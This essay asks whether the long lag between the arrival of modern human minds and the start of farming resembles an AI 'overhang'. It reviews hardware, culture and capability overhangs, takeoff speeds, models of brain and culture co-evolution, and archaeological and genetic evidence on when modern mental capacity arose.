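# Does the long gap between modern human minds and advanced technology resemble an AI overhang?

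## What is the lag, and what is an overhang?

*Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years but has farmed for only about the last 12,000, and cities, writing and industry are more recent still. Before farming, people hunted and gathered with tools that changed very slowly, even though their brains were probably about as capable as ours for much of that time (how much is disputed). Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) treat this history as a precedent. They think human ability went largely unused until some missing condition was met, then had rapid effects, and that AI could jump in the same way. They call such unused capacity an "overhang". Other writers conclude from the same history that progress goes no faster than people can build up knowledge and pass it on, and they expect AI to change the world gradually.

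### How long the lag was

"The lag" here means the time between the appearance of people with roughly modern mental capacity and the rapid growth of technology that began with farming. Measuring it requires choosing an event to mark each end.

The oldest fossils that researchers commonly assign to *Homo sapiens* come from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco and are about 300,000 years old. That date is fairly new. A team led by Jean-Jacques Hublin published it in 2017, and older accounts start later: the archaeologist Colin Renfrew (2006), in *Becoming Human*, a lecture to the British Academy, puts the origin of the species in Africa at some 200,000 years ago. The main spread out of Africa followed about 50,000 to 60,000 years ago. The climate warmed from around 12,000 years ago, and the first settled villages and farms of western Asia date from roughly then or a little after. Cities grew up in Mesopotamia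 not long after 4000 BC, with writing soon to follow, and steam-powered industry took hold in Britain only about 250 years ago. Subtracting one date from another gives these lags, in years:

| Starting event | To farming (12,000 years ago) | To writing (about 5,000 years ago) | To industry (about 250 years ago) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest fossils (300,000 years ago) | 288,000 | 295,000 | just under 300,000 |
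| Renfrew's date for the species (200,000 years ago) | 188,000 | 195,000 | just under 200,000 |
| Spread out of Africa (60,000 years ago) | 48,000 | 55,000 | just under 60,000 |

The length of the lag depends much more on where it starts than on where it ends. Moving the end from farming to industry lengthens it by a quarter at most, while moving the start from the spread out of Africa back to the earliest fossils multiplies it by six. At 25 years per generation, the lags in the table range from a little under 2,000 generations to about 12,000. Most of the uncertainty about the lag's length therefore comes from not knowing when people first had modern minds, for which skulls are poor evidence.

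The lag also did not end everywhere at once. The figure of twelve thousand years applies to western Asia. Farming started separately in north China with millet, in south China with rice and in Central America with maize, and it came later in West Africa. People in Australia continued to hunt and gather. Renfrew therefore insists that there was no single farming revolution, only many separate histories that started from the same human material.

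He also gave the puzzle its usual name, the "sapient paradox". The argument behind it comes from genetics. Researchers can use DNA from living people around the world to build a family tree, whose branches outside Africa go back to the people who left about 60,000 years ago. All their descendants, whether in Australia, Europe or the Americas, have fully developed language, which would be hard to explain unless the emigrants already had the capacity for it. Renfrew concludes that a child born today differs very little in innate capacity from one born 60,000 years ago, and that genetic change therefore cannot account for settled life, cities or writing.

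He therefore divides the human story in two. During the "speciation" phase, genes and culture changed together until the species had taken its present form. During the "tectonic" phase (from the Greek for carpenter), genetic change mattered much less, and people remade their lives through what they built and through shared conventions such as property and money. The paradox is the delay, and Renfrew (2013) asks in the summary of a later talk, *Archaeological Evidence for Mind*, "So what took so long?"

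Even Renfrew dates the delay inconsistently, though. In his lecture, he starts the tectonic phase with the spread out of Africa, so most of the delay falls within that phase. In his talk, he starts the phase with farming, 10,000 years ago, and counts from the origin of the species, which gives a delay of some 190,000 years. The longer figure is more striking, but it assumes that the mind was complete when the species originated 200,000 years ago. The lecture's argument from shared language reaches back only to the people who left Africa 60,000 years ago.

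### Overhang as spare hardware

In AI, the word "overhang" first referred to computers. In a 2010 conference paper, *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Anders Sandberg of Oxford examined a popular forecast. Several prominent researchers had reasoned that cheap computers would exceed the processing power of the human brain within a few decades, that software with human-level abilities would probably follow within another two decades, and that human-level AI would therefore probably exist before 2060. Shulman and Sandberg asked what would happen if the software came late.

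In the blog post *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg (2010) observed that computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold. Machine intelligence had not improved on anything like that scale. One explanation is that AI depends on rare ideas and slow experiments that have to come one after another. In that case, ten thousand researchers working for a year would probably not get as far as one thousand working for ten.

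Sandberg then compares two cases. If hardware is the main obstacle, the first human-level AI will run on about the largest machine its builders can afford, leaving no computing power for more copies. Further growth then has to wait for better chips. If software is the main obstacle, hardware keeps improving long after it is good enough. Once the right program is written, its builders can run many copies at once, or a much faster one. Sandberg called this surplus computing power a "hardware overhang". Suppose, for illustration, that computing power per dollar doubles every two years and the program arrives twenty years after a suitable machine became affordable. After those ten doublings, the money that would once have paid for one copy pays for about a thousand. Sandberg concludes that an early breakthrough should bring gradual change and a late one abrupt change, and that it is hard to argue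 coherently for a breakthrough that is both late and gradual.

In this argument, slow progress in knowledge produces the overhang, because hardware accumulates unused in the meantime. The gradualist reading of prehistory also relies on knowledge accumulating slowly, so showing that early people lacked knowledge does not by itself rule out an overhang. It still matters whether the knowledge, once it came, arrived all at once, as a single program might, or a little at a time.

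Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon discussed "computing overhang" in their 2012 chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. *Computing Overhang*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, defines it as a situation in which new algorithms can exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than before. The entry's early text gave the example of a chess program, which can use a more powerful computer to search more moves ahead. This helps, but such brute force is probably not the best use of the machine. In the sense that matters for the comparison with prehistory, a "compute overhang" exists when the world has more computing hardware than current AI methods can use well, so that the developers of a better method could scale it up at once.

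The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea a wider setting in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, he models the growth of a machine's intelligence as

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

where optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. An overhang lowers the denominator. If a project can multiply its hardware just by buying more, or if its AI can read the whole internet in a short time, improvement becomes cheap for a while. The unread internet in that example is a "culture overhang", a store of recorded human knowledge that an AI system can absorb without having to rediscover it.

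One participant in the group's discussion made the good objection that a system would probably have read most of the internet before reaching human level, since its developers would presumably have used every easy source of improvement while it was still much less capable. Another participant answered that the ability to use a resource might itself arrive in one step, since a system that cannot read gets nothing from a library, but admitted that the sudden arrival of reading would then need explaining. An overhang requires a reason why nobody could have used the resource gradually before then.

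The term has since taken on several meanings. *Taboo “compute overhang”*, a forum post, complains that researchers use it in conflicting ways. When the post's author asked friends what it meant, the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post dismisses this definition as useless because how much hardware is enough depends entirely on how good the methods are. It prefers to say that an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. *Cruxes for overhang*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses the term in discussing regulation. There it refers to how far leading laboratories could quickly raise their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and the rules allowed it.

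### Overhang as unused ability

By January 2026, "overhang" could also refer to how people use AI, rather than to the machines themselves. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) describes a "capability overhang" as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), from the same month, defines it as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them, and tries to measure it by comparing typical customers with heavy ones. The definitions differ slightly, since a firm can use a tool constantly and gain very little. In both, the overhang consists of abilities that models are already known to have but that most people don't fully use.

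"Capability overhang" can also mean the gap between the abilities a model has and the ones it shows. A model may fail a problem when the user asks for only the answer but solve it when the user asks for the working, and its developers may not know what a better prompt or a little more training would bring out. This gap differs from spare hardware and unused tools in what changes when it closes. Applying better methods to spare hardware creates abilities that no system had before, while better prompting reveals an ability the model already gained in training. Wider adoption of a tool changes the economy without changing the model.

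Prehistory does not fit neatly under any of these. If algebra is a kind of software for the brain, a woman 60,000 years ago who could have learned it but had nobody to teach her resembles spare hardware. If she already had the ability and lacked only an occasion to use it, she is closer to the model with the bad prompt. The comparison with idle tools is the weakest, because it needs a user separate from the tool.

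Still, all the versions share three requirements, which can serve as a test. First, there must be a stored capacity. Second, a missing condition must keep anyone from using that capacity gradually. Third, once the condition is met, the release must be fast enough to surprise someone extrapolating from what came before. OpenAI's version meets the third requirement poorly. The company writes that the overhang it describes will not disappear on its own and may widen, which sounds more like slow adoption than a sudden release.

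The land speed record shows all three parts. It was the nearest match in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, which searched several hundred graphs of technical progress for a technology that some outside force had halted and that then caught up. Progress stopped in 1939, when the war turned industry to other work, and did not properly resume until 1963. Meanwhile, aircraft makers had developed the jet engine (the stored capacity), but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958 (the missing condition). The first record by a jet car, in 1963, began two years of very rapid gains. Speeds still did not quite return to the old trend, and then they stalled again. AI Impacts concluded that it had found no good example of an overhang.

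That result counts against expecting a leap in AI after a temporary ban. It is less relevant to prehistory, because what held people back from farming was not an outside prohibition of the kind AI Impacts was looking for. In the same search, AI Impacts found a closer parallel but set it aside because the cause of the delay lay within the technology itself. The capacity of fibre-optic cables levelled off for a time because the next generation of cable needed three changes to work together, where most earlier generations had needed one. When engineers had all three, capacity quickly returned to its old trend line.

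### Fast by which clock?

"Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to transforming it. "Discontinuous progress" is a separate idea, meaning progress far above what extrapolating the earlier trend would have predicted. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures such a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain. In computer chess, an advance in 2007 equaled a little over five years of progress at the previous rate. Much larger jumps are rare, but AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists ten events that each equaled more than a century of earlier progress on at least one measure.

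A takeoff can be fast without any such jump. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay about a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep. In the model, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years.

Whether three years is fast depends on how speed is measured. Bostrom uses calendar time, starting when AI reaches human level. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano instead compares growth with earlier growth, and calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. It also matters whether we measure the technology or its economic effect. *A “slow takeoff”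 might still look fast* points out that AI could improve steadily for years while it remained a small part of the economy, so that output would eventually jump without any jump in the technology.

The two clocks give opposite answers for the end of the lag. In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), AI Impacts applied Christiano's test to all of history, checking whether output had ever doubled in some number of years without first having doubled in four times that number. It found two cases. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, and no earlier doubling had taken as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture, and probably no earlier doubling had taken as little as 24,000 years. At the rate of growth just before 10,000 BC, a doubling would have taken something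 like 45,000 years. Estimates of world output this early are little better than educated guesses, and AI Impacts is less sure of the older case. If the figures are roughly right, though, the coming of farming was faster than a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense but slower than a slow takeoff on Bostrom's calendar. Even during the quicker doubling, which ended in 3000 BC, world output would have grown by only about 2% in thirty years.

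## What do the two readings claim, and what evidence would tell them apart?

On both readings, people with modern minds lived for a very long time with simple technology. The readings differ on what those people lacked and whether AI systems lack something similar. Listing each argument's premises makes it easier to see which parts archaeology could settle.

### The argument for a jump

1. People had roughly modern mental capacity tens of thousands of years before they farmed.
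2. Something else was missing, such as a stable climate or a large enough population.
3. Once the missing condition arrived, technology grew far faster than it had during the wait.
4. AI systems, or the hardware they run on, may hold latent capacity in the same way.
5. AI capability may therefore jump when somebody supplies whatever is missing.

Archaeologists can check this argument's claims about prehistory, but only evidence about AI can show whether AI systems have latent capacity. The prehistoric case also gives no direct reason to expect a jump in AI capability within months, because the growth that ended the lag was fast only compared with the lag itself.

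A more developed version starts much further back, with the split between humans and other apes. We shared an ancestor with chimpanzees only a few million years ago, and our brains are only three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's, yet we have spread across the planet and reshaped much of it. At some point, fairly modest evolutionary changes seem to have had enormous effects. If AI developers also make modest changes, they might reach a similar point.

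Critics have two main replies. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence, so the late surge may only mean that selection for intelligence strengthened late, as the researcher Paul Christiano has argued. Human success may also owe more to culture than to individual intelligence. People who expect a jump can answer both replies with a theory in which brains and culture drive each other's growth.

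### A simulation of brains and culture

Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, model that theory in a computer simulation. They assume that larger brains are harder to feed, grow and give birth to, but can hold more knowledge that helps an animal survive or have more offspring. An animal can gain this knowledge through its own trial and observation (asocial learning) or from others (social learning).

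The simulation starts with 50 groups of 10 individuals, who have small brains, know nothing and learn only on their own. Offspring inherit their parent's brain size and tendency to copy others, with occasional mutations. After learning, one in ten moves to another group, and some die before they can reproduce. Individuals that learn on their own gain an amount of knowledge that depends on their brain size, while those that copy gain a share of what their parent or another adult knows. Nobody can know more than their brain can hold.

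In a simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues, the risk of death rises with the square of brain size. An individual that knows nothing has a 1% chance of dying at brain size 10 and a 25% chance at size 50, and it cannot survive at size 100. Knowledge lowers the risk. They ran the simulation for 200,000 generations, which would cover the five or six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

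They count a simulated species as having cumulative culture when its average member knows far more than a lone learner could work out. The test is whether an individual with an average brain and nobody to copy would have less than a 0.1% chance of reaching the group's average level of knowledge. They admit that the cut-off is arbitrary. Most simulated species never reached it, and the chance of doing so depended on four conditions:

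- Copying had to be accurate. In runs that began with asocial learners, it had to be almost perfect. In runs that began with social learners, accuracy above about 85% was enough under a wide range of settings.
- Knowledgeable individuals had to have slightly more offspring than others, but only slightly. When they had many more, brains grew through asocial learning, differences in the tendency to copy disappeared, and populations often died out.
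- Asocial learning had to be good but not too good. Somebody must discover things worth copying, but if everyone can easily discover them alone, copying brings little advantage.
- The environment had to reward knowledge well enough to pay for a large brain.

Accurate copying matters because losses compound. If each generation kept 85% of what the previous one knew and discovered nothing new, about a fifth of the knowledge would remain after ten generations, compared with about nine-tenths if each generation kept 99%. When conditions were right, a feedback loop began in which knowledge supported larger groups, larger groups gave learners more to copy, and the growing stock of knowledge favoured larger brains.

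This loop makes a take-off in human evolution plausible, but it fits the idea of an overhang poorly. In the simulation, unused brain capacity raises the risk of death and brings no benefit. Among the simulated species that relied mainly on social learning, brain size and knowledge had a correlation of 0.99 (both on a logarithmic scale), so capacity grew roughly in step with the knowledge available to fill it. People could still have had minds capable of algebra long before anyone invented it, since a brain full of knowledge about animals, plants and relatives could presumably have held other knowledge instead. In that case their brains were full, but their ability to learn other things went unused.

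The simulation also does not cover the lag. Muthukrishna and colleagues write that once cumulative culture is under way, the dynamics change in ways their model does not capture. The model does not include farming, writing or changes in climate. It therefore helps explain how people came to depend on culture, but not why they then took so long to start farming.

The evolutionary part also warrants caution. The researchers set the copying accuracy and mating pattern for each run, although both would have evolved in reality. They compared their results with real animals only roughly, and the match was uneven. The correlation between brain size and group size was 0.72 among simulated social learners and roughly 0.5 to 0.6 in primates. The correlation between brain size and the length of the juvenile period was 0.17 among the simulated learners and 0.61 in primates, though the two measures of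 that period differ.

*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* sets the harder test of predicting brains of actual human size, about 1.3 kg in an average woman, because a factor that favours larger brains might still produce ones much too small or too large. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* discusses a competing model that fits human brain and body sizes with a mixture of 60% ecological challenges, 30% cooperative ones and 10% competition between groups. This model and the cultural theory could both be right, but the cultural theory isn't settled.

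A 2019 version of the argument extends the theory to AI, where the missing condition is good enough asocial learning. Once systems can discover things well on their own, they can start learning from one another, and their abilities should then rise very quickly. Large language models developed in a different order, first learning by imitating human text and later receiving large amounts of trial-and-error training. The AI researcher Rohin Shah also replied at the time that AI may not need social learning at all, because it does not share human limits on brain size and lifespan.

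Social learning may not be a separate ability that somebody could add. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes has argued that people may develop it during childhood from more general traits such as attention, memory and temperament. If so, an AI system's ability to learn from others might improve gradually along with its other abilities, rather than through a single change.

### The argument for gradual progress

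1. Modern minds alone produced little technology for tens of thousands of years.
2. Later people achieved more because they inherited knowledge that no one person could have invented.
3. Building up such knowledge and passing it on takes time, however intelligent the individuals are.
4. AI progress depends on the same process, so it will be gradual.

In *What Makes Us Smart*, Henrich (2023) defends the view of human history behind this argument. He attributes human brilliance to people sharing information across communities and generations rather than to innate brainpower, and he expects larger and better-connected networks to innovate faster. On this view, a person today can do far more than a chimpanzee largely because of what other people have already worked out.

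A well-known experiment supports part of this. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave a large set of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The tests were meant to check the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that humans differ from other apes mainly in social skills that develop early and let children take part in a culture and learn from it. Tomasello and Moll (2010) explain that all three species did about equally well on problems involving space, quantity and causes, but the children were far ahead on tasks involving learning by imitation, communicating with gestures and reading others' intentions. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have done better on all the tasks.

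The result is weaker evidence about adults. Their much greater reasoning ability could come from brain development after age two and a half, from years of learning from others, or from both. The children had also spent more than two years among people who taught them things. So the experiment is good evidence that humans have an early advantage in learning from others, but it cannot show that untaught adults would reason about the physical world no better than apes.

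Gradualists use the same comparison to argue that AI should not make a jump like the one that separated humans from chimpanzees. The ancestors of both species had almost no culture to absorb, so natural selection did little to improve their ability to absorb it, and without that ability culture could not build up. Once our ancestors escaped this trap, they gained both the ability and the stock of knowledge, and each made the other more valuable. Language models were never in the trap, because their developers could train them on a vast store of human writing from the start. That store grows slowly compared with the models, so the same double gain should not happen again, at least until AI systems themselves add a great deal to human knowledge.

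This is a reasonable objection to treating the chimpanzee comparison as a forecast, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that knowledge takes time at any level of intelligence. If models can absorb in months what people took millennia to work out, then human history was slow partly because people had to discover things for the first time. Gradualists can answer that AI developers have been drawing on human knowledge for years, with steady gains, and that going beyond it will require new discoveries. That answer assumes that models' ability to use human knowledge will keep improving smoothly, with no sudden gain in understanding, and that AI systems cannot make discoveries much faster than people. Critics dispute the second assumption because many of the limits on human learning, such as sleep and death, are biological.

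### Predictions that differ

Prehistory cannot settle those claims about AI, but it can help show which account of the lag is better. The two lead to different expectations about three kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | If an outside change released stored capacity | If accumulating knowledge set the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Separated populations | Change starts at about the same time wherever conditions improve, in small populations as well as large ones | Change starts earlier and goes faster in large, well-connected populations |
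| Growth after the trigger | A sharp break from the earlier trend, then a slowdown as people use up the stored capacity | A smooth acceleration as population and knowledge grow together |
| Losses of technology | Uncommon while good conditions last | Common in small or isolated groups |

These tests work best when the missing condition is outside human control, such as the climate. If the missing condition was a larger population or inherited knowledge, an overhang would produce much the same pattern as slow accumulation.

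The evidence from separated populations is mixed. In *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001) note that several populations independently began to use plants much more heavily after the last ice age, and often went on to farm. They know of no population that did so during the ice age, even though people by then were otherwise quite sophisticated. That suggests a common outside cause. But the starts were spread over 5,000 years, or some 200 generations, which is close together only in comparison with a lag of 48,000 years.

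Events after the ice age fit accumulation better. Rising seas cut several regions off from one another, which Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, treats as a natural experiment. In the passage that Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* quotes, he ranks the regions by their technology in about 1500. The Old World came first, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by land area. Larger areas could support more people and so, on his account, more inventors. But four regions are a very small sample. A random ranking would match the order of land area one time in 24, and the regions also differed in which plants and animals people could domesticate.

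Growth after the trigger is harder to read than it looks. Kremer reasons that one person's use of an idea does not stop anybody else from using it, so a larger population benefits from more ideas. Better technology then feeds more people. For most of history, he predicts, the growth rate of population should be proportional to its size:

(1/P) × dP/dt = gP

where P is population and g is a constant. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. If one doubling took 8,000 years, the next would take 4,000 and the one after that 2,000. Looking back, we would see a very long flat stretch followed by a steep rise, even though no stored capacity had been released. The steepness of the rise is therefore poor evidence for an overhang. Better evidence would be a break at a particular date, after which growth was much faster than the size of the population would predict. Kremer finds that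 the long record supports his equation, but the record consists of rough estimates for the early periods, which could easily hide a break.

Tasmania is the best-known case of apparent losses. According to Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012), skilled toolmakers crossed a land bridge from Australia and settled Tasmania 34,000 years ago, but by the 18th century Tasmanians hunted with rocks and crude clubs. In between, they were isolated for about 10,000 years, which Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* calls the longest isolation on record.

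Henrich proposed in 2004 that Tasmania's population, about 4,000 in the 18th century, had at some point become too small to maintain complex skills. He reasoned that most people who copy a difficult skill do it a little worse than their teacher, and a few do it better. A large population usually has enough of these better learners to keep the skill alive or improve it, but a small one may have none for a generation, and the skill declines.

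If he is right, the Tasmanians kept modern minds and a mild climate while their technology got simpler, which is hard to explain if only capacity and climate mattered. But Tasmanians did not necessarily lose every tool they lacked. Mainland Australians may have invented some of those tools after the sea cut Tasmania off. People may also drop a tool because they no longer need it. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity, although Muthukrishna and colleagues call that critique misplaced.

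Both readings could be partly right, since whatever delayed the start of farming may not have set the pace afterwards. Richerson and Boyd's *Institutional Evolution in the Holocene* describes a history in which people first evolved the capacity for cumulative culture, over several hundred thousand years, and formed large, complex societies much later. Together with their work on climate, this suggests that farming had to wait for the ice age to end, but that people then still had to work out crops, tools and institutions. In western Asia, getting from the first farms to the first cities took about another 6,000 years.

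## Was the capacity there before the technology?

The argument for a jump begins with the premise that people had roughly modern minds tens of thousands of years before they farmed. Nobody can test a prehistoric mind, so researchers have to infer mental capacity from tools, ornaments, skulls and DNA, and each of these inferences requires a further assumption.

### Why tools cannot settle it

Inferring simple minds from simple tools rules out latent capacity in advance, because latent capacity is ability that does not show in what people achieve. Minds would then count as modern only once technology did, so there could never be a lag. It is just as circular to assume that anyone with a skull like ours had a mind like ours, since every crude toolkit then becomes proof of unused ability.

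In *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* (American Scientist, 2011), the archaeologist John Shea notes that when people today need a quick cutting edge and knock flakes off a river pebble, the result is often indistinguishable from the work of *Homo habilis*, an early human species that lived about two million years ago. Shea also sorted tools from eastern African sites between 284,000 and 6,000 years old by five basic ways of working stone. He found wide variation throughout, with no steady build-up of new methods and no revolution, and concluded that the earliest members of our species did not behave very differently from later ones. But his pebble example weakens that conclusion, because if very different minds can make similar tools, continuity in the tools is poor evidence that the minds stayed the same.

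Toolkits also changed at different times in different places. According to *Longstanding behavioural stability in West Africa extends to the Middle Pleistocene*, people at Mieso in Ethiopia kept making tools in an older style for around 60,000 years after newer methods appeared elsewhere in eastern Africa.

A tool that is hard to make still proves that somebody was able to make it, but the absence of such tools is only weak evidence that nobody could.

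### What living populations share

A stronger argument relies on living people rather than tools. Children from every living population can learn to read, do algebra and write software if taught. Renfrew's argument from shared language also applies to these skills. It extends further back within Africa, because some populations there separated long before 60,000 years ago. The simplest explanation is again that their common ancestors already had the capacity. Otherwise the capacity must have evolved twice, or evolved in one population and reached the other through interbreeding.

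Jakobsson, Bernhardsson and colleagues (2025), in *Homo sapiens-specific evolution unveiled by ancient southern African genomes*, sequenced DNA from 28 people who lived in what is now South Africa between 10,200 and 150 years ago. They estimate that this population separated from all others between 310,000 and 240,000 years ago. They also conclude that, starting about 150,000 to 200,000 years ago, few if any genes flowed into the far south until about 1,400 years ago. The Khoe-San, the indigenous peoples of southern Africa, are partly descended from this ancient population, which contributed about 79% of the ancestry in 25 Khoe-San genomes chosen for having little recent mixture. The simplest explanation is that the capacity to learn modern technology predates the separation and is therefore at least 240,000 years old.

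That date is open to dispute. Ragsdale, Weaver and colleagues (2023), in *A weakly structured stem for human origins in Africa*, put the earliest split among living populations at only 120,000 to 135,000 years ago. Many older estimates assume that populations divide like the branches of a tree. Ragsdale and colleagues instead fitted models in which our ancestors belonged to two or more populations that exchanged members for hundreds of thousands of years, and these models matched the genetic data much better. They attribute the disagreement among earlier estimates to unsuitable models. *Estimating divergence times from DNA sequences* gives about 250,000 years for the Khoe-San split, while *African evolutionary history inferred from whole genome sequence data* has the Khoe-San lineage clearly separate from some African groups by 160,000 years ago and from others by 120,000 to 100,000. Ancient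 DNA removes the distortion caused by recent migration, but it does not settle which model of the deeper past is right. Even the younger dates are roughly twice as old as Renfrew's.

Interbreeding is the other weak point in the genetic argument. Jakobsson and colleagues think genes may have flowed out of southern Africa in pulses, perhaps as early as 70,000 years ago, so a useful mutation that arose in the south could have spread north. Ragsdale and colleagues estimate that about four lineages in every 100,000 moved each generation between the ancestors of the Nama, a Khoe-San people, and those of eastern Africans. In a population of 10,000, that is one migrant every two or three generations. So little migration would barely reduce the genetic differences between two populations, but it could spread a gene that gave its carriers a large advantage. The genetic argument therefore can't rule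 out one late and very useful mutation. Many slightly useful mutations seem less likely to have all spread this way.

### Beads, pigments and engraved ochre

People in Africa were making things with no obvious practical use long before 50,000 years ago. *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language* describes ochre mixed into pigments and sea shells pierced for stringing from around 100,000 years ago, and plaques engraved with geometric patterns from around 80,000 years ago at Blombos Cave in South Africa. *The Small Mammal Sequence from the c. 76 – 72 ka Still Bay Levels at Blombos Cave* also reports shell beads and polished bone tools from layers of about the same age. *Earliest Stone-Tipped Projectiles from the Ethiopian Rift Date to >279,000 Years Ago* reports that people at Herto, in Ethiopia, carefully stripped the flesh from three skulls at least 154,000 years ago, probably as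 a ritual.

Researchers usually infer that these people shared conventions, since a bead can only signal something to others who know what it means. Some of the objects also took several planned steps to make. Blombos strengthens the case because it lies in the region where Jakobsson and colleagues found no sign of incoming genes for so long. If its occupants were ancestors or close relatives of the later southerners, their abilities did not depend on a mutation that arrived from elsewhere afterwards. Nobody has DNA from the people who made the beads, though, so the connection is a guess.

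A bigger difficulty is that Neanderthals seem to have done some of the same things. Shea cites João Zilhão and Francesco d'Errico, who point to pigments, pierced beads and burials at Neanderthal sites. Neanderthals may also have had the relevant capacity, which would make it older than our species. Or beads and pigments may require less mental ability than archaeologists have assumed, in which case they are a poor test of the abilities behind writing or engineering.

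The early finds are also patchy. Erella Hovers and Anna Belfer-Cohen, whose work Shea discusses in American Scientist, observed that such behaviour appears at a few sites, or for a few thousand years in one region, and then vanishes. A population is very unlikely to have lost the mental capacity for making beads and later evolved it again. Something else, perhaps population size, must have affected whether people used the abilities they had, as we would expect if the capacity was latent. But wood, feathers and body paint rarely survive, so some of the gaps may be due to poor preservation. People with somewhat less capable minds than ours might also have made such things only occasionally.

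### The case for a late change

Skulls give the best physical evidence that brains kept changing. Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018), in *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, used CT scans to reconstruct the inside of 20 fossil *Homo sapiens* braincases. Brain size was already within today's range 300,000 years ago, but the early braincases were long and low, whereas ours are round. In *The evolution of modern human brain organization*, his account of the work, Neubauer writes that only fossils younger than 35,000 years have the fully modern shape and that the final change happened between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago.

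That range is wide partly because the sample has a gap. Archaeology's *New Thoughts on Human Brain Evolution* (2018) reports that four of the skulls are between 120,000 and 115,000 years old, and that the next oldest are 36,000 years old. The modern shape could have appeared at almost any time in between.

Rounding particularly involved the parietal region, which helps to combine different kinds of information, and the cerebellum, which has roles in movement, language and social thought. In babies today, the braincase becomes round in the few months around birth, while the brain's wiring is forming. Neubauer therefore suspects that early brain development changed, but he acknowledges that a new shape did not necessarily bring new abilities.

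Zollikofer, Bienvenu and colleagues (2022), in *Endocranial ontogeny and evolution in early Homo sapiens*, doubt that the brain was responsible for the shape at all. The brain almost stops growing at five or six, but the face and the base of the skull grow until adulthood. A difference caused by the brain should therefore already be visible in children, while one caused by large faces pulling on the skull should appear later. The researchers restored the skulls of a child and an adult from Herto, about 160,000 years old, and compared them with more recent fossils from Israel and with living people. The fossil children's braincases did not differ significantly from those of modern children (P = 0.36), but the adults' did (P = 0.002). They infer that brains were probably modern in structure by 160,000 years ago. But they had only three fossil children, all near the edge of modern variation,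 and such a small sample could easily miss a moderate difference.

The archaeologist Richard Klein instead used behavioural evidence to argue for a late change in the brain. In *Anatomy, Behavior, and Modern Human Origins*, Klein (1995) held that the earliest physically modern Africans left much the same archaeological remains as Neanderthals. In his view, undisputed art, standardised bone tools, fishing and much denser populations appeared only between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago. Earlier advances in toolmaking had coincided with increases in brain size, so he thought another change in the brain was the simplest explanation. In a later paper, which MIT OpenCourseWare excerpts, he proposed "a selectively advantageous genetic mutation".

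Klein admitted that the change must have been in the brain's organisation, since its size had been roughly modern for more than 100,000 years. He also admitted that researchers can learn almost nothing about organisation from skulls. The main evidence for the mutation is therefore the behaviour it is supposed to explain. The polished bone tools and engravings from Blombos also predate his transition by more than 20,000 years.

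Genetics could in principle break the circle, but the evidence for two promising genes has weakened. Stanford Magazine's *RED ALL OVER* reports that Klein welcomed a study that dated the human version of *FOXP2*, a language-related gene, to around 100,000 years ago. Researchers later found the same version in Neanderthals. Another candidate was a variant of *TKTL1* that scientists had linked to the growth of more neurons in the frontal lobe and reported in 99.97% of modern people. Jakobsson and colleagues point out that 32% of the copies in living Khoe-San people are the older, Neanderthal-like version, so the newer one can hardly be essential to a modern mind. They think that many different combinations of genes can produce a modern human. Other genes may still have mattered, particularly ones that control when and where the body makes proteins, but researchers have not found the mutation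 Klein proposed.

Change could also have been gradual, if culture and minds kept improving each other. Weber (2023), in *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity*, looked for this joint development in 193 fossil skulls from the past seven million years. In his statistical model, brain size grows about four times faster after a turning point 113,000 years ago. But the standard error on that date is 64,000 years, and the recent skulls include Neanderthals as well as our own species. Zollikofer and colleagues found that early *Homo sapiens* had braincases at the upper end of today's range, so brains in our own line have probably shrunk a little since. If culture kept improving minds, it probably did so by changing wiring or temperament, which can't be detected from brain size.

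### How much of the lag would remain?

The candidate dates imply very different lags before farming began in western Asia 12,000 years ago:

| Evidence used to date the capacity | Years ago | Lag before farming, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Deepest population split, Jakobsson and colleagues | 310,000–240,000 | 298,000–228,000 |
| Brain structure inferred from Herto, Zollikofer and colleagues | 160,000 | 148,000 |
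| Deepest population split, Ragsdale and colleagues | 135,000–120,000 | 123,000–108,000 |
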